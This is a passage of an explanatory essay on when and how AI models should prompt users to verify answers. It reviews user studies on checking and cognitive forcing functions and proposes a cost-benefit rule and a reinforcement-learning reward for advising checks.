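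People predictably lost trust in a false claim after finding that no evidence supported it. The more useful result is that only half of the participants looked for evidence, although they had a button for it. Even that is a high rate by ordinary standards. In the survey reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), only 12 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information cross-checked it, while 30 followed the advice.

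The assistant in the experiment never gave true information, so the results can't show whether a check would lead people to reject good advice. A check that lowered trust in all answers would have looked as successful as one that lowered trust only in wrong answers.

### Where to send the user

Telling users to "look it up" can be bad advice. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted other AI tools tended to answer more accurately, but people who opened ordinary web pages didn't. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily lead back to the same mistake. On a different set of questions, other AI tools may do no better than web pages. The value of checking depends on whether the source is likely to contain the same error. For a labetalol dose, the leaflet in the box is a much safer choice than a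 web page or another AI tool.

General instructions on how to check can work, but they can also make people wary of accurate information too. In an experiment with 636 participants, *Empowering social media users* found that a guide to fact-checking made people more likely to verify news posts but less willing to share news, whether true or false. People became better at telling true news from false after they had done some checking. This suggests that the benefit comes from checking, and that instructions alone mostly produce suspicion.

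### Making people think before they accept an answer

A required step can make users form their own view before they accept the AI's, instead of making them look something up. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt hasty judgments.

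Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to delay an AI's suggestion on 199 people. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once, and some of them also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The others had to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

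| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think about the AI's suggestions reduced overreliance but did not raise overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and a rough estimate is that accuracy on the others fell from about 72% to 67%. A 19-point gain on wrong suggestions and a 5-point loss on right ones would cancel out if about 21% of suggestions were wrong. If only 10% were wrong, forcing people to think about every suggestion would make them less accurate overall.

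It would be better to use the step only when an answer is unusually likely to be wrong or an error would do much more harm than a false alarm. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to every meal, as a system that can't detect errors would have to.

People also found the forced-thinking versions more complex, and gave the least favourable ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 1,000 answers would take more than eight hours. Users who resent this may turn the feature off or switch to another assistant, losing its protection.

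The benefit may also be uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% at choosing the best replacement. The rest improved from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant change. Both groups improved about equally at the simpler task of finding the right ingredient. A step that only requires patients to compare two numbers should therefore exclude fewer of them than one that requires reasoning about a drug.

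### When an assistant should recommend a check

An assistant needs a rule that spends the user's patience where it matters. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong, and acting on the error would do harm H. A check costs the user c and uncovers an error with probability s. Checking is worthwhile when

p × s × H > c.

Suppose an assistant gives a dose of labetalol that has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking the leaflet takes two minutes and would reveal an error 90% of the time. If the patient would give up a week, or about 10,000 minutes, to avoid taking five times the right dose, the expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 450 minutes. The check takes only two, so the assistant should recommend it. Now suppose the assistant gives an oven temperature with the same 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would waste 30 minutes. If checking also takes two minutes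 and catches 90% of errors, the expected benefit is only 1.35 minutes, so the assistant should not recommend it. These numbers are invented, but the two cases differ so much that better estimates would hardly change the decision.

The rule can also give the lowest probability of error at which a check is worthwhile, which is about 7% for the oven temperature and about 0.02%, or one in 4,500, for the dose. Confidence training can help a model judge whether its risk of error is above 7%, but no method described so far can distinguish a risk of one in 4,500 from one in 1,000. Whether to advise checking a dangerous answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much harm an error could do, rather than on the model's confidence.

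Under the rule, the assistant would tell users to check practically every dose. It would be better for the assistant to retrieve the prescribing information, compare the dose with it, and quote the relevant line beside its answer. It could then keep its strongest warning for doses that don't match the source or for which it found no source.

To train a model to make this choice, a developer could use reinforcement learning on questions with known answers and reward the decision to give advice. If a share u of users follow the advice, the average rewards are:

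| | No advice | Advice to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 0 | −u × c |
| Answer wrong | −H | −H + u × (s × H − c) |

Advising a check raises the expected reward by u × (p × s × H − c), so the model earns the most reward by following the rule. It still loses points for every wrong answer, so it can't gain by making mistakes and advising people to check them.

This reward scores each answer separately, so it doesn't account for habituation. A developer could correct for that by subtracting a penalty for the use of the user's attention. If the penalty for each piece of advice is equivalent to one minute and only 30% of users follow the advice, the threshold for the oven temperature rises from 7% to 20%. A more accurate version would score a whole series of answers and lower u as the advice becomes more frequent.

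The same reasoning helps in choosing between advising users to check an answer and requiring them to. Suppose 30% of users follow the advice, and everyone completes a required check unless they have turned it off. The required check then catches more errors as long as more than 30% of users leave it on. For a drug dose, catching more errors probably justifies some annoyance to users.

The numbers are hard to obtain. Developers would need specialists to estimate harm, and user experiments to measure how often people follow the advice and how often their checks succeed. None of the user experiments described here tested a model trained in this way. LACIE, which uses a simulated listener, comes closest, but the people in its human test couldn't look anything up. A proper test would give one group a warning on every answer, another a warning only where the model recommends one, and a third no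 warning. It would run for weeks, so that people had time to get used to the warnings, and count both the errors they caught and the correct answers they rejected.
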